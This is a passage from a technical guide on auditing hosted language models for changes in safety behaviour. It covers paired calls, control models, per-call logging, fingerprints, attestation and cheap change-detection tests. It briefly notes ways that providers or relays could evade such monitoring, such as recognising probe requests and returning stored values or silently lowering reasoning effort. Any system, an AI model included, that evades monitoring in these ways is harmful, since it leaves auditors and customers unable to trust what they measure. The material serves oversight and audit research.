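| Regression, 5 groups (one per gift recipient) | 0.012 |
| Regression, 15 groups (one per recipient and model) | 0.17 |
| Shuffling early and late answers within each of the 15 groups | 0.26 |

Answers to the same question resemble one another, so the regression estimates its uncertainty from whole groups of answers. With only five groups, this estimate is unreliable and can easily be too small. The regression result alone would have indicated drift within 36 minutes. Żatuchin trusts the shuffling test more, and it gives no good evidence of a change. The brand counts for two of the three models were also flawed, because they consisted mostly of fragments of longer words. For Gemini alone, the shuffling test gave p = 0.48.

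The same kind of regression did worse on another team's data, in which ChatGPT had answered the same questions 100 times. Żatuchin ran it separately on 180 sets of answers to politically neutral questions, as a placebo, and it flagged drift in 142 of them. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full distribution of early and late answers, flagged none. That test did flag 16% of the sets for the political questions, so the lack of drift found over 36 minutes is little evidence about longer windows. Żatuchin has since amended the protocol to use the shuffling test or a regression across all groups.

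### Random order and paired calls

The auditor should send the calls in random order within the window. If the auditor tests all of attack A before attack B, a change partway through the run will mostly affect B.

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) bases its entire audit on this principle. Many customers reach a model through a relay, a company that resells access to it and can secretly lower the reasoning effort they paid for. The audit sends the relay the same puzzle twice in quick succession, once at the paid effort and once at a low effort, in random order. If the relay handles both requests the same way, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. If the paid answer is consistently better, the relay must be treating the requests differently.

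To decide when they have seen enough, Zhang and colleagues imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the paid answer each time. After s wins and l losses (ties do not count), the gambler has

E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)ˢ (1 − f)ˡ df

where f is the fraction of the money staked on each bet, and the integral averages over all fractions from 0 to 1. If the relay is cheating, these bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Six wins in a row give 18.1 and seven give 31.9, so the audit can certify a relay after seven straight wins.

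In tests on a relay that Zhang and colleagues controlled, the audit certified every honest service and 3.7% of those that had lowered the effort. Six of seven commercial relays failed the audit for at least one model. The method needs puzzles that a model can solve only at the higher effort, and for 7 of 27 models, including GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found none at a reasonable price.

They argue that stored results from an earlier date could not replace the paired calls. With identical settings, the accuracy gap between Gemini 3 Flash's two effort levels ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 on four dates in October and November 2026. Some of this variation may be due to chance. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.27, but each audit used only 26 to 104 pairs. A rough calculation from the published accuracies suggests that chance alone would produce that much variation about a third of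 the time. Pairing is justified whether or not the variation is due to chance, because both requests reach the service in the same state.

A researcher comparing two attacks can copy this design by sending each harmful request under A and under B together, in random order. Zhang and colleagues add a random identifier to every request to stop the relay from reusing a stored answer, so the texts are no longer identical. If a safety audit needs such an identifier, the identifier should have the same length and position in every wave.

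Pairing cannot compare March with June, because nobody can send a June request to March's system. The auditor needs controls instead.

### Three controls and how they fail

An open-weight model on the auditor's computer is the best check on the audit instrument. No provider can change its weights, its system prompt or the load on its server. If its refusal rate falls between March and June, the cause must be in the auditor's setup, such as the judge or the parser. If its rate stays the same, a change in the audited system's results is less likely to come from the instrument. The control fails if the auditor updates the software or replaces the graphics card between waves. It can also miss drift in the judge that affects only how it scores the hosted model's style of answer. Beyer and colleagues found that the gap between their two judges differed even among four models derived from Mistral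 7B.

A second hosted model, tested in the same hours, can be affected by some things that don't affect a local model, such as the date, network problems and busy periods. If both hosted models change and the local one does not, something outside the auditor's setup probably affected both. But a second model from the same provider may share the first model's safety filter. If the provider tightens that filter, both refusal rates rise, and an auditor who subtracts one change from the other will conclude that nothing happened. A model from another provider avoids this problem, but that provider may change its own rules between waves.

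Auditors can send harmless prompts to the audited system to help distinguish a policy change from a serving fault. A new rule about weapons should not affect answers to geography questions, but a fault that corrupts tokens or sends requests to the wrong server could affect answers on both topics. When Dai and colleagues tested refusals about abortion, they used an article on skilled workers as a harmless control.

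This control fails if the prompts are too close to the policy boundary. "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?", from XSTest, is harmless, but a stricter filter might well block it. Beyer and colleagues argue that audits should always report such wrongful refusals alongside safety, so the audit should include these prompts and report their results separately. The control needs questions that no plausible safety rule would cover. They should not be too easy, because a model with a fairly serious fault can still name the capital of France. Questions that the system answers correctly about three times in four leave room for the score to fall.

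Retraining is the hardest case for harmless prompts. New weights can change the answers to geography questions as well, so a change in both kinds of prompt does not prove a serving fault. The table shows the most likely explanation for some combinations when the refusal rate on harmful prompts has changed:

| Harmless prompts, same system | Second hosted model | Local model | Most likely explanation |
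|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | New safety rule, or retraining aimed at refusals |
| Changed | Steady | Steady | Serving fault or new weights |
| Steady | Changed | Steady | Shared safety filter, if the provider is the same |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | The auditor's prompts, parser or judge |

A small control set can look steady even when its refusal rate has changed. With 50 control prompts and a refusal rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error for the change between two waves is about 12 points, so a seven-point shift could easily go unnoticed. The control list should therefore be about as long as the main one.

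### Controls from another date

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem in platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and let treatments join or leave over time. Suppose a new drug joins in the second year. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* defines the drug's concurrent controls as the patients who joined the control group from then on, and the drug's non-concurrent controls as those who joined in the first year.

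Using both groups gives the trial more patients and so more statistical power. But if patients were already doing better in the second year for some other reason, the drug will look better than it is. The review *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* warns that such trends can bias estimates and increase false positives. *Developing generic templates to shape the future* lists causes including changes in the patients, in standard care and in how doctors assess the outcome, the last of which closely resembles a change of judge.

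An auditor who compares one model's June result with another model's stored result from March is using a non-concurrent control. Sometimes the stored result is the only one available because the provider has retired the other model. Relabelling the stored answers removes differences between the judges, but not differences in how or when the models ran.

The trials offer a less obvious lesson about proportions. If the ratio of treated patients to controls changes during a trial, a time trend can bias the result even when every period has its own controls, according to *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*. Suppose an audited model and a control model both refuse 90% of prompts in March and 84% in June. An auditor on a tight budget divides the calls unevenly:

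| | March calls | June calls | Refusals in all | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 100 | 400 | 90 + 336 = 426 | 85.2% |
| Control model | 400 | 100 | 360 + 84 = 444 | 88.8% |

The audited model appears 3.6 points less safe than the control, although the two models were equally safe throughout. The simplest protection is to keep the same ratio of audited to control calls in every wave, and in every hour within a wave. Comparing the models separately within each month also removes the error in this example.

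A control provides weaker evidence in an audit than in a clinical trial, where doctors can randomly assign patients to the drug or the control group on the same day. An auditor cannot randomly assign a prompt to March or June. Heavy traffic on the same afternoon may also affect the two hosted models differently.

### How many prompts, and how many waves

Beyer and colleagues point out that common safety lists have only 100 to 500 prompts. In their example, an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts has a true success rate between 41.7% and 58.3%. A comparison of two waves is even less precise because both rates are uncertain.

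If each wave of an audit uses 500 prompts and finds a refusal rate of 90%, that rate has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The difference between two waves has a standard error of √2 × 1.34, or 1.9 points. These figures cover only chance variation in the prompts and answers. If serving conditions, the date and other temporary influences also shift each wave's true rate, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference rises to √(2 × (1.34² + 2²)), or 3.4 points.

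Adding prompts reduces only the first part:

| Prompts per wave | Standard error, chance only (points) | With variation between waves (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| No limit | 0.0 | 2.8 |

The hypothetical drop from 92% to 85% had a 95% interval of 2.6 to 11.4 points. Including the same variation between waves widens the interval to −0.1 to 14.1 points, so the drop might be no more than an ordinary difference between waves.

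Asking each prompt several times within a wave does not lower this limit either. It does give a better picture of individual prompts, and Żatuchin offers a rule for how many answers each one needs. The auditor runs a pilot with about ten answers per prompt and estimates two variances, one between prompts and one among answers to the same prompt. Reliability is the share of the variance in the prompts' averages that comes from real differences between prompts. With n answers each, it is

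reliability = between / (between + within / n)

Setting this to 0.8 gives n = 4 × within / between. In the earlier case, the model always refused 360 of the 400 prompts and refused the other 40 one time in five. The variance is 0.058 between prompts and 0.016 within them, so n is 1.1, which rounds up to two answers per prompt. In one of Żatuchin's studies, which used 250 different questions, a single answer was enough. For five versions of one gift question, the estimate was 56 answers, with no upper limit. Żatuchin had previously recommended fixed numbers of repeats but withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data.

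Detecting a change on a single prompt takes more answers. In Żatuchin's simulations of brand counts, five answers under each of two conditions detected a large difference less than a quarter of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 answers per condition. Refusals are yes-or-no results, so the number needed will differ, but five is unlikely to be enough for them either.

The auditor needs more waves to reduce the error caused by variation between them. Splitting the 500 prompts into five runs of 100 on separate days, in both March and June, lowers the standard error from 3.4 points to √(2 × (1.34² + 2²/5)) = 2.3 points, with no extra calls. This works only if the disturbances on the five days are independent. A fault that lasts all week would affect all five runs if they were on consecutive days, so it is better to spread them over a month.

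The 2 points are an assumption, and each auditor has to measure the real value by repeating the full audit during a period with no known changes. Suppose the refusal rates from five repeats have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. This standard deviation already includes the chance variation in the answers, so the standard error of a difference between two waves is √2 × 2.4, or 3.4 points. Five repeats give only a rough estimate, and the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.9 points.

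## What to log, and what the log can show

The audit script should save a full record of every call, including failed ones. An auditor can resend a prompt or relabel an old answer months later, but cannot recover a field that the script did not save.

### One record for each call

The table shows a record from the invented June audit. The model and all the values are made up.

| Field | Example | Doubt it settles |
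|---|---|---|
| Requested identifier | model-x-latest | Did both waves ask for the same model? |
| Returned model string | model-x-2026-05-20 | Did the alias move to a new version? |
| Backend fingerprint | none returned | Did the provider report a different configuration? |
| Request IDs | provider: req_81f04c; auditor: june-217-b | Is this a duplicate? Did the request arrive? |
| Time sent (UTC) | 2026-06-09 14:03:27 | Did the call coincide with a fault or an announced change? |
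| Access route and region | provider's own API, called from Frankfurt | Did both waves use the same host? |
| Parameters | temperature 1; limit 2,000 tokens; reasoning effort not sent; no system prompt; standard service tier | Did a setting or a default change? |
| Prompt hash | 9f2c41d7… | Is the prompt the same to the last character? |
| Raw answer | whole reply, in file 217-b | Would another judge label it differently? |
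| Stop reason | normal end | Did the answer hit the token limit or a filter? |
| Latency | 6.8 seconds | Was the service slow? |
| Retries | 1 | Did an earlier attempt fail? |
| Errors | attempt a: server error at 14:03:21 | Could the failure have been a refusal? |
| Judge version | judge weights and rubric (hashes), parser 1.3; label: partial answer | Did the instrument change? |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text, and changing even a single space gives a completely different hash. Facchini's script wrote every prompt to a file. The files from September 2025 and September 2026 are identical byte for byte, so a change in the prompts cannot explain a change in the answers.

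Recording times in UTC avoids confusion over summer time. An audit at 09:00 in Berlin runs at 08:00 UTC in early March but at 07:00 UTC in June. Each call needs its own timestamp, not just a running number. In five of Facchini's October 2026 runs, the repetition number gives the order of the calls but not how much time passed between them.

The auditor should also record settings left at their defaults, because the provider can change a default, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2's thinking time. Even an explicit setting may not take effect. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page warns that the service tier, which determines the speed and price of a request, may differ from the one the customer asked for. The reply includes the tier that OpenAI used.

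Saving the whole reply is safer than saving only the text. OpenAI's replies have a separate field for refusals, so a script that saves only the ordinary text may record a refusal as an empty answer. The replies also include the number of tokens the model used for reasoning and the number the server read from its cache. A halving of the average number of reasoning tokens between March and June, at the same effort setting, would be good evidence of a change in the model or in how OpenAI serves it.

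A normal stop reason does not prove that the model itself wrote the answer. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that a refusal by a provider's safety layer can arrive as an ordinary, successful reply. It reports five different messages of this kind. One, which said that safety measures had flagged a cybersecurity topic, ended 38 runs of Claude Opus 5. These messages use fixed wording, so an auditor with the raw text can search for them and count filter refusals separately from the model's own. OpenAI's screening also stopped some attempts at a task while letting identical ones continue.

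Request IDs help diagnose failed calls. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends logging the ID that the server returns, and customers can also attach their own. If a call times out without a reply, OpenAI's support team can use the customer's ID to check whether and when the company received the request. IDs also help identify duplicates, such as the one Facchini found, from a retried call, among 248,401 logged calls.

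The access route matters most when the auditor uses a router such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts. The forum post *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your …* discusses a 2025 paper by Arun Jose, which reported that reasoning models sometimes write illegible chains of thought. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the work and found that the result depended heavily on the host, even among hosts that seemed to store the weights at the same precision. Jose accepted that bad serving setups had contaminated the results. Price doesn't reliably indicate precision, since for one Llama model the most expensive host used 8-bit weights while a cheaper one used the original 16-bit weights.

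### The missing model string in Facchini's 2025 wave

In the first wave, on 14 September 2025, Facchini sent 21,600 calls to four models but did not store the model string from the replies. Facchini later had to work out from other records which models had answered.

The collection code shows which identifiers the script requested. For the models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, billing records support this, because their input-token totals match Facchini's to within a few per cent. OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back to September 2025, so only the code shows that the script called gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. That was also the only one of the four models that Facchini could audit again under the same identifier in 2026, so the comparison over a year depends on the model with the weakest record.

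The gap is probably harmless, since Facchini logged the requested and returned names for every call in 2026 and they always matched. But billing totals are a poor substitute for a returned name on each reply. Each model received 5,400 calls, so even if the totals agreed to within 3%, for example, about 160 calls could have gone to another model. Nobody can now recover the missing names, and by September 2026 Facchini could no longer retest three of the four models. Auditors should download their usage records right after each wave, since a provider may not keep them for a year.

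### What providers return and promise

OpenAI's replies contain an ID, the time, the model string, the stop reason and the token counts. The response headers add a request ID and the processing time in milliseconds. Anthropic's replies also include a stop reason, and Facchini's 2026 logs include model strings returned by Anthropic, Google, Mistral and the host for DeepSeek.

The model string an API returns does not always identify the version. When *the name is not the model* called gemini-3.1-pro-preview in June 2026, Google's own API returned only that alias. OpenRouter returned a dated version of the name, but when that dated version was requested directly from Google, Google's API replied that it did not exist.

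The companies' promises about versions differ in wording:

| Provider | Promise for a fixed version | Behaviour of aliases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Snapshots keep "performance and behavior" consistent | An alias can move to a newer snapshot |
| Anthropic | Since Claude 4.6, an undated name denotes one fixed snapshot | Aliases "update over time" |
| Google | None found for the whole served system | An auto-updated alias points to the latest stable model |

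OpenAI makes the broadest promise, but also advises customers to run their own evaluations. Anthropic's promise covers only the model. Even a Google model name that contains a version number may not always refer to the same model. From 8 October 2026, Google routed requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It documented the change, but an auditor who missed the notice would have been testing a different model under the old name.

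Auditors can log even less when they test a chatbot. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclose which dated snapshot the chatbot runs. An auditor can record only the date, the account, the subscription plan and whatever name the interface displays.

### Why fingerprints do not settle the matter

Some OpenAI replies also contain a "system fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether the fingerprint stays the same. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent one prompt repeatedly to six OpenAI model names from a single account, with fixed settings, and collected 69,600 fingerprints.

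The snapshot that Facchini audited in all three waves, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, returned 163 fingerprints in 11,600 calls. The most common one appeared in only 8.4% of them, so two calls picked at random from those two months would have matched at most 8.4% of the time. Even the steadiest snapshot returned 37 fingerprints. A single new fingerprint in June is therefore almost no evidence that something important has changed since March. It may reflect only a change in hardware or software that leaves the answers the same.

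A large collection of fingerprints can still show which snapshot an alias points to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots in the study, which fits OpenAI's documentation of the alias. But this method may soon stop working, because OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated and its newer Responses API does not return it.

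Fingerprints are more useful for a control model on the auditor's own computer. By default, vLLM builds the fingerprint from its software version and a hash of the configuration, including the model and its numerical precision. If the fingerprint differs between March and June, the auditor has changed the control. A fingerprint from somebody else's server is much weaker evidence, because the operator can replace it with any text or switch it off.

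### One version string, two refusal rates

A log is good evidence of what the auditor sent and received. It cannot show a hidden system prompt, filter or route, and an unchanged model string does not prove that the system is unchanged.

The Gemini test sent 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's API and through OpenRouter at the same time. Eleven judge models rated the answers, and by their median rating 12% were harmful through Google and 57% through OpenRouter. The test then used OpenRouter to pin two routes, labelled Vertex and AI Studio, which both returned the same dated string. The model complied only through Vertex on 25 of the 99 prompts that could be compared, and only through AI Studio on none.

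Compliance under that dated string also fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days. That is a much larger drop than chance would produce with 100 prompts, though OpenRouter may have divided the calls between hosts differently from day to day. The test covered only one alias and used an unusual system prompt that told the model to be as helpful as possible, so gaps this large may be rare. The route labels also came from OpenRouter, and the author could not confirm them.

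On one route, about a tenth of the refusals cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule. The log shows that the author's prompt contained no such rule, but not whether the model made it up or a hidden layer inserted it.

Three changes could explain the drop from 92% to 85% in the invented audit. If the judge had changed, a complete log would show it in the judge version. If the alias had moved to a different model, the returned model string would probably show it. But if the provider had only loosened a rule, every field except the answers could be the same in June as in March.

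### Linking a published evaluation to the served system

An auditor may want to use a provider's published safety results as the earlier wave. This requires a chain of custody, a documented link between the system the provider evaluated and the one deployed today.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) looked for this link in the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. A complete link requires a named version of the evaluated system, a version identifier that customers can see in the API, and an account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit the old claims. None of the 13 companies met all three requirements.

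The study also included four small probes of live services. Behaviour varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated requests with deterministic settings. The fourth probe examined answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a refusal count would miss. The study does not attribute these differences to particular causes. The 30-day variation may not reflect a policy change, since batching alone can change answers even at temperature zero.

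Seven of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's similar review published numerical safety results, but none fully linked those results to the model snapshots that customers use. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced each result. Anthropic came closest. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

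None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to check that the system behind the API was the one described in the report, and none tied its content policy to a particular model version. One person scored the providers and a second checked the evidence. The scores cover only public information, and providers may well keep better records internally.

### The attribution problem

Auditors cannot fully close this gap with better logging. Camargo (2026) shows in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that two systems can give identical answers for different internal reasons, and calls this the inference attribution problem.

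Suppose a model would begin its answer to some request with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. The provider wants "Sorry" 90% of the time. Software outside the model can achieve this by adjusting the raw score of each token before the random draw:

new score = old score + ln(desired probability / original probability)

It adds ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, to the score of "Sorry", and ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, to the score of "Sure". The draw then gives "Sorry" 90% of the time. The provider could also retrain the model until it produced 90% and 10% without the adjustment. Answers from the two systems would have identical statistics, so an auditor could not tell them apart with any number of test prompts.

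The same calculation works for any set of probabilities, as long as the original model gives every desired token a nonzero probability. An auditor may therefore detect that the answers have changed but be unable to tell which part of the system changed them. Camargo argues that hidden prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings create the same ambiguity, although the proof covers only adjustments to token scores.

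The proof limits how certain auditors can be, but they can still judge which explanation is more likely. In the proof, the outside software can make a different, perfectly chosen adjustment for every context. Real filters are cruder and often leave traces, such as an error code or a change confined to one topic. Camargo also notes that access to log probabilities or open weights can narrow down the cause. Camargo does not claim that major providers secretly steer answers this way.

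### Change records, signatures and proofs

Further progress depends on providers supplying more information. The easiest step would be to keep a dated record of changes to the whole system. Release notes already provide part of this record. OpenAI's changelog, for example, dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November 2026. Eight of the nine providers covered by Abraham and Bucknall publish release notes, but only two flag changes relevant to safety.

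Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to disclose, within a fixed period, every change to system prompts, classifiers, routing, tools or computing budgets. An auditor could then check whether anything changed between March and June. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist, because the rule would cost money, expose them to more scrutiny and make quiet updates harder. Auditors would also have to trust that the record was complete.

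An auditor's log is an ordinary file, so a provider could dispute its contents. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that providers attach a digital signature to each reply, which anyone could check with a published key. This would require only one pair of keys per provider and one signature per reply. The proposed signature covers the stop reason and any calls to outside tools, because it is meant to catch intermediaries that tamper with them. For a safety audit, it should also cover the answer, the model string and the time. The signature would prove what the provider sent, but not which system produced it.

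The log can also include a hash of the deployed model. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available, so an auditor can query the same version in June as in March. This shows that a commercial service can offer fixed versions, but the auditor still has to trust Replicate to run the deployment that the hash identifies.

Attestation reduces the need for that trust. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that measures the software loaded into it and signs a statement of what it found. Camargo suggests a statement of the form

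R = Sign(H(weights), H(policy), H(sampler), H(code), time)

where H is a hash. If the March and June statements had the same hash for the weights but different hashes for the policy, the auditor would know that the provider had changed its policy and kept the model. The provider would not have to reveal the policy. The auditor would still not know what the new rule said, or how many points it added to or took off the refusal rate.

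The statement covers only what runs inside the protected area, so a filter or router outside it could change unnoticed. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. They name cost as the main obstacle, because large services would need suitable hardware, extensive engineering and a key-management system, which does not yet exist for AI.

Zero-knowledge proofs would also let a provider prove that a model with a given hash produced an answer, without revealing the weights. Researchers are still developing them for AI models. Like attestation, they require the provider's cooperation, so they don't help an auditor who has only API access.

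## Detecting changes between audits and deciding when to repeat one

A full safety audit is too slow and expensive to run every day, and a system can change while its model identifier stays the same. Researchers have therefore developed cheap tests that an auditor can run every hour between audits. These tests can show that a model's answers have changed, but not whether the service has become less safe, so the auditor also needs a rule for when to repeat the audit.

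### Comparing two samples of answers

The auditor collects one sample of answers during the audit and another later, then estimates how likely such different samples would be if nothing had changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) made this a practical test for hosted models. The reference sample can come from the same service on an earlier date or from a copy of an open model that the auditor runs.

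Their test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. If two March answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two June answers, but a March answer and a June answer match at only 15, the model has probably changed. To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two months many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original one.

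In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical change about three times in four. The changes included lower-precision weights and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one host) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

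*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the same test much weaker. When a host replaced a smaller model with a lower-precision copy, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. The distance between two copies of one model could also be quite large, even with a reputable host, because different serving software can change the answers.

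### How log-probability tracking works

A sampled token shows only which token was drawn, but some interfaces also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these values to detect changes very cheaply. Its script sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. It repeats the call because rounding makes the values fluctuate slightly.

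The script averages each token's log probability over the calls in each sample. It then takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and averages these differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average in sample 1 − average in sample 2|

If a token is missing from one reply's list, the script gives it the lowest log probability in that reply, since its true value cannot be higher.

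Here is an invented example with two tokens and three calls per month:

| | "The" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| March calls | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22 |
| March average | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| June calls | −0.60, −0.58, −0.62 | −1.05, −1.07, −1.03 |
| June average | −0.60 | −1.05 |
| Absolute difference | 0.09 | 0.15 |

S is the average of 0.09 and 0.15, which is 0.12. In ordinary probabilities, "The" fell from about 60% to 55% and "It" rose from about 30% to 35%.

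A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the difference between the two months. There are 20 ways to divide the six calls into two groups of three. The real division gives a difference of 0.12, as does the same division with the groups swapped. All the others give less than 0.07, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest possible with three calls per month. With ten calls per month there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can fall to about 0.00001.

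Log probabilities greatly reduce the number of answers an auditor needs. An auditor who saw only the sampled tokens would need about 1,500 answers in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%.

### Comparison with other methods

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters by training the models further, deleting some weights or adding random noise, in amounts from tiny to severe. They measured each method's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

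| Method | What it sends | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Re-running a benchmark | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for sending every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than re-running the benchmark, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. It also detected smaller changes. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted weights, log-probability tracking could reliably detect the loss of about one in a thousand. Re-running the benchmark could do so only when one in sixteen were gone, and model equality testing only when half were.

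Hosted models may behave differently because most are far larger than the ones in this test. The method also works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, 23% of the endpoints that replied (164 of 710) returned them.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, which is 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely. Fireworks, a hosting company, had nine changes on 14 endpoints, or 2.2 per endpoint per year.

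Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. These models can change between audits even though anyone can download a fixed copy, because the host decides how to run them. One of the other three changes affected GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform. A GPT-4o snapshot that Chauvin and colleagues tracked at OpenAI showed no change over the same months.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, but their combined tracking time was only 6.9 years, so the result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

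No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some providers in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Why the alarm threshold is so high

Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues compared an endpoint's latest 24 samples with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent 100-value average.

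The tracking covered about 375,000 endpoint-hours, so an ordinary 5% significance test run every hour would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no model had changed. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Li tested a judge's scores at the 5% level after every new observation and got a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed. In runs with a real change, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change.

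Li's own monitor avoids this problem with a betting test like the one in the relay audit by Zhang and colleagues. The test's limit on false alarms holds however often the auditor checks. The 12-standard-deviation rule has no such guarantee. Researchers chose it cautiously, without any confirmed changes to calibrate it against.

A stricter rule also misses more changes or finds them later. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off and notes that the change may be in the refusal policy as well as in the model.

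### Changes the alarm can miss

An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The change in the worked example had an S of only 0.12, so it would not have set off the alarm, though a permutation test with enough calls would have detected it.

Daily cycles can also go unnoticed. Each group of 24 hourly samples covers a whole day, so a regular difference between day and night averages out. A weekly cycle would be detected only if it produced a very large jump from one day to the next. Comparing neighbouring days can also miss a gradual change. If a provider introduced a change evenly over two weeks and S between the old and new versions was 1.4, neighbouring days would differ by only about 0.1. Comparing each new day with a fixed reference sample from the day of the audit, as well as with the previous day, would solve this problem.

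Filters are the most serious gap for a safety audit. The letter "x" would not trigger a filter that blocks questions about weapons, or a router that sends only sensitive requests to another model. Facchini records that Claude Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, when Anthropic redeployed it with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Even a perfect test of the weights would not have detected this change.

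Providers can also interfere with the test. They could recognise the "x" requests and return stored values, although this might create inconsistencies that others could detect. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there. It did not impose this limit on its own API.

### Border inputs

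Most interfaces return no log probabilities. For these interfaces, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use "border inputs" in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. These are prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely, so repeating the same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero.

A small change in the model breaks a tie between two tokens. Suppose both have the same raw score, so each appears half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share rises only to 50.25%. At temperature 0.001, the software multiplies the gap by a thousand, and the token appears more than 99.9% of the time. If one token were already well ahead, the same update would have no visible effect.

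The auditor finds border inputs with a script that sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one first token. The script samples each border input 50 times as a reference, and later sends five of these inputs three times each. If an answer that used to vary has become constant, the model has probably changed.

Three answers to one prompt are not enough, because when two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match a quarter of the time by chance. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is only about 0.1%.

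In tests on altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only the answers reached 0.61 at the same price. Chauvin and colleagues also searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. The method fails when the interface hides the model's reasoning, because auditors then cannot see the first token. It also needs a very low temperature, which auditors cannot set on GPT-6 Astra.

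A field test that monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days found eight lasting changes. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year. The cause of one change is publicly documented. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin's blog post *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* uses this as its example of a change that was technically public but easy for customers to miss.

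Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the two rates are hard to compare because the endpoints and alarm rules differed. The border-input study counted only changes with at least four stable days on either side, so it would have missed a fault as short as the one that corrupted Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

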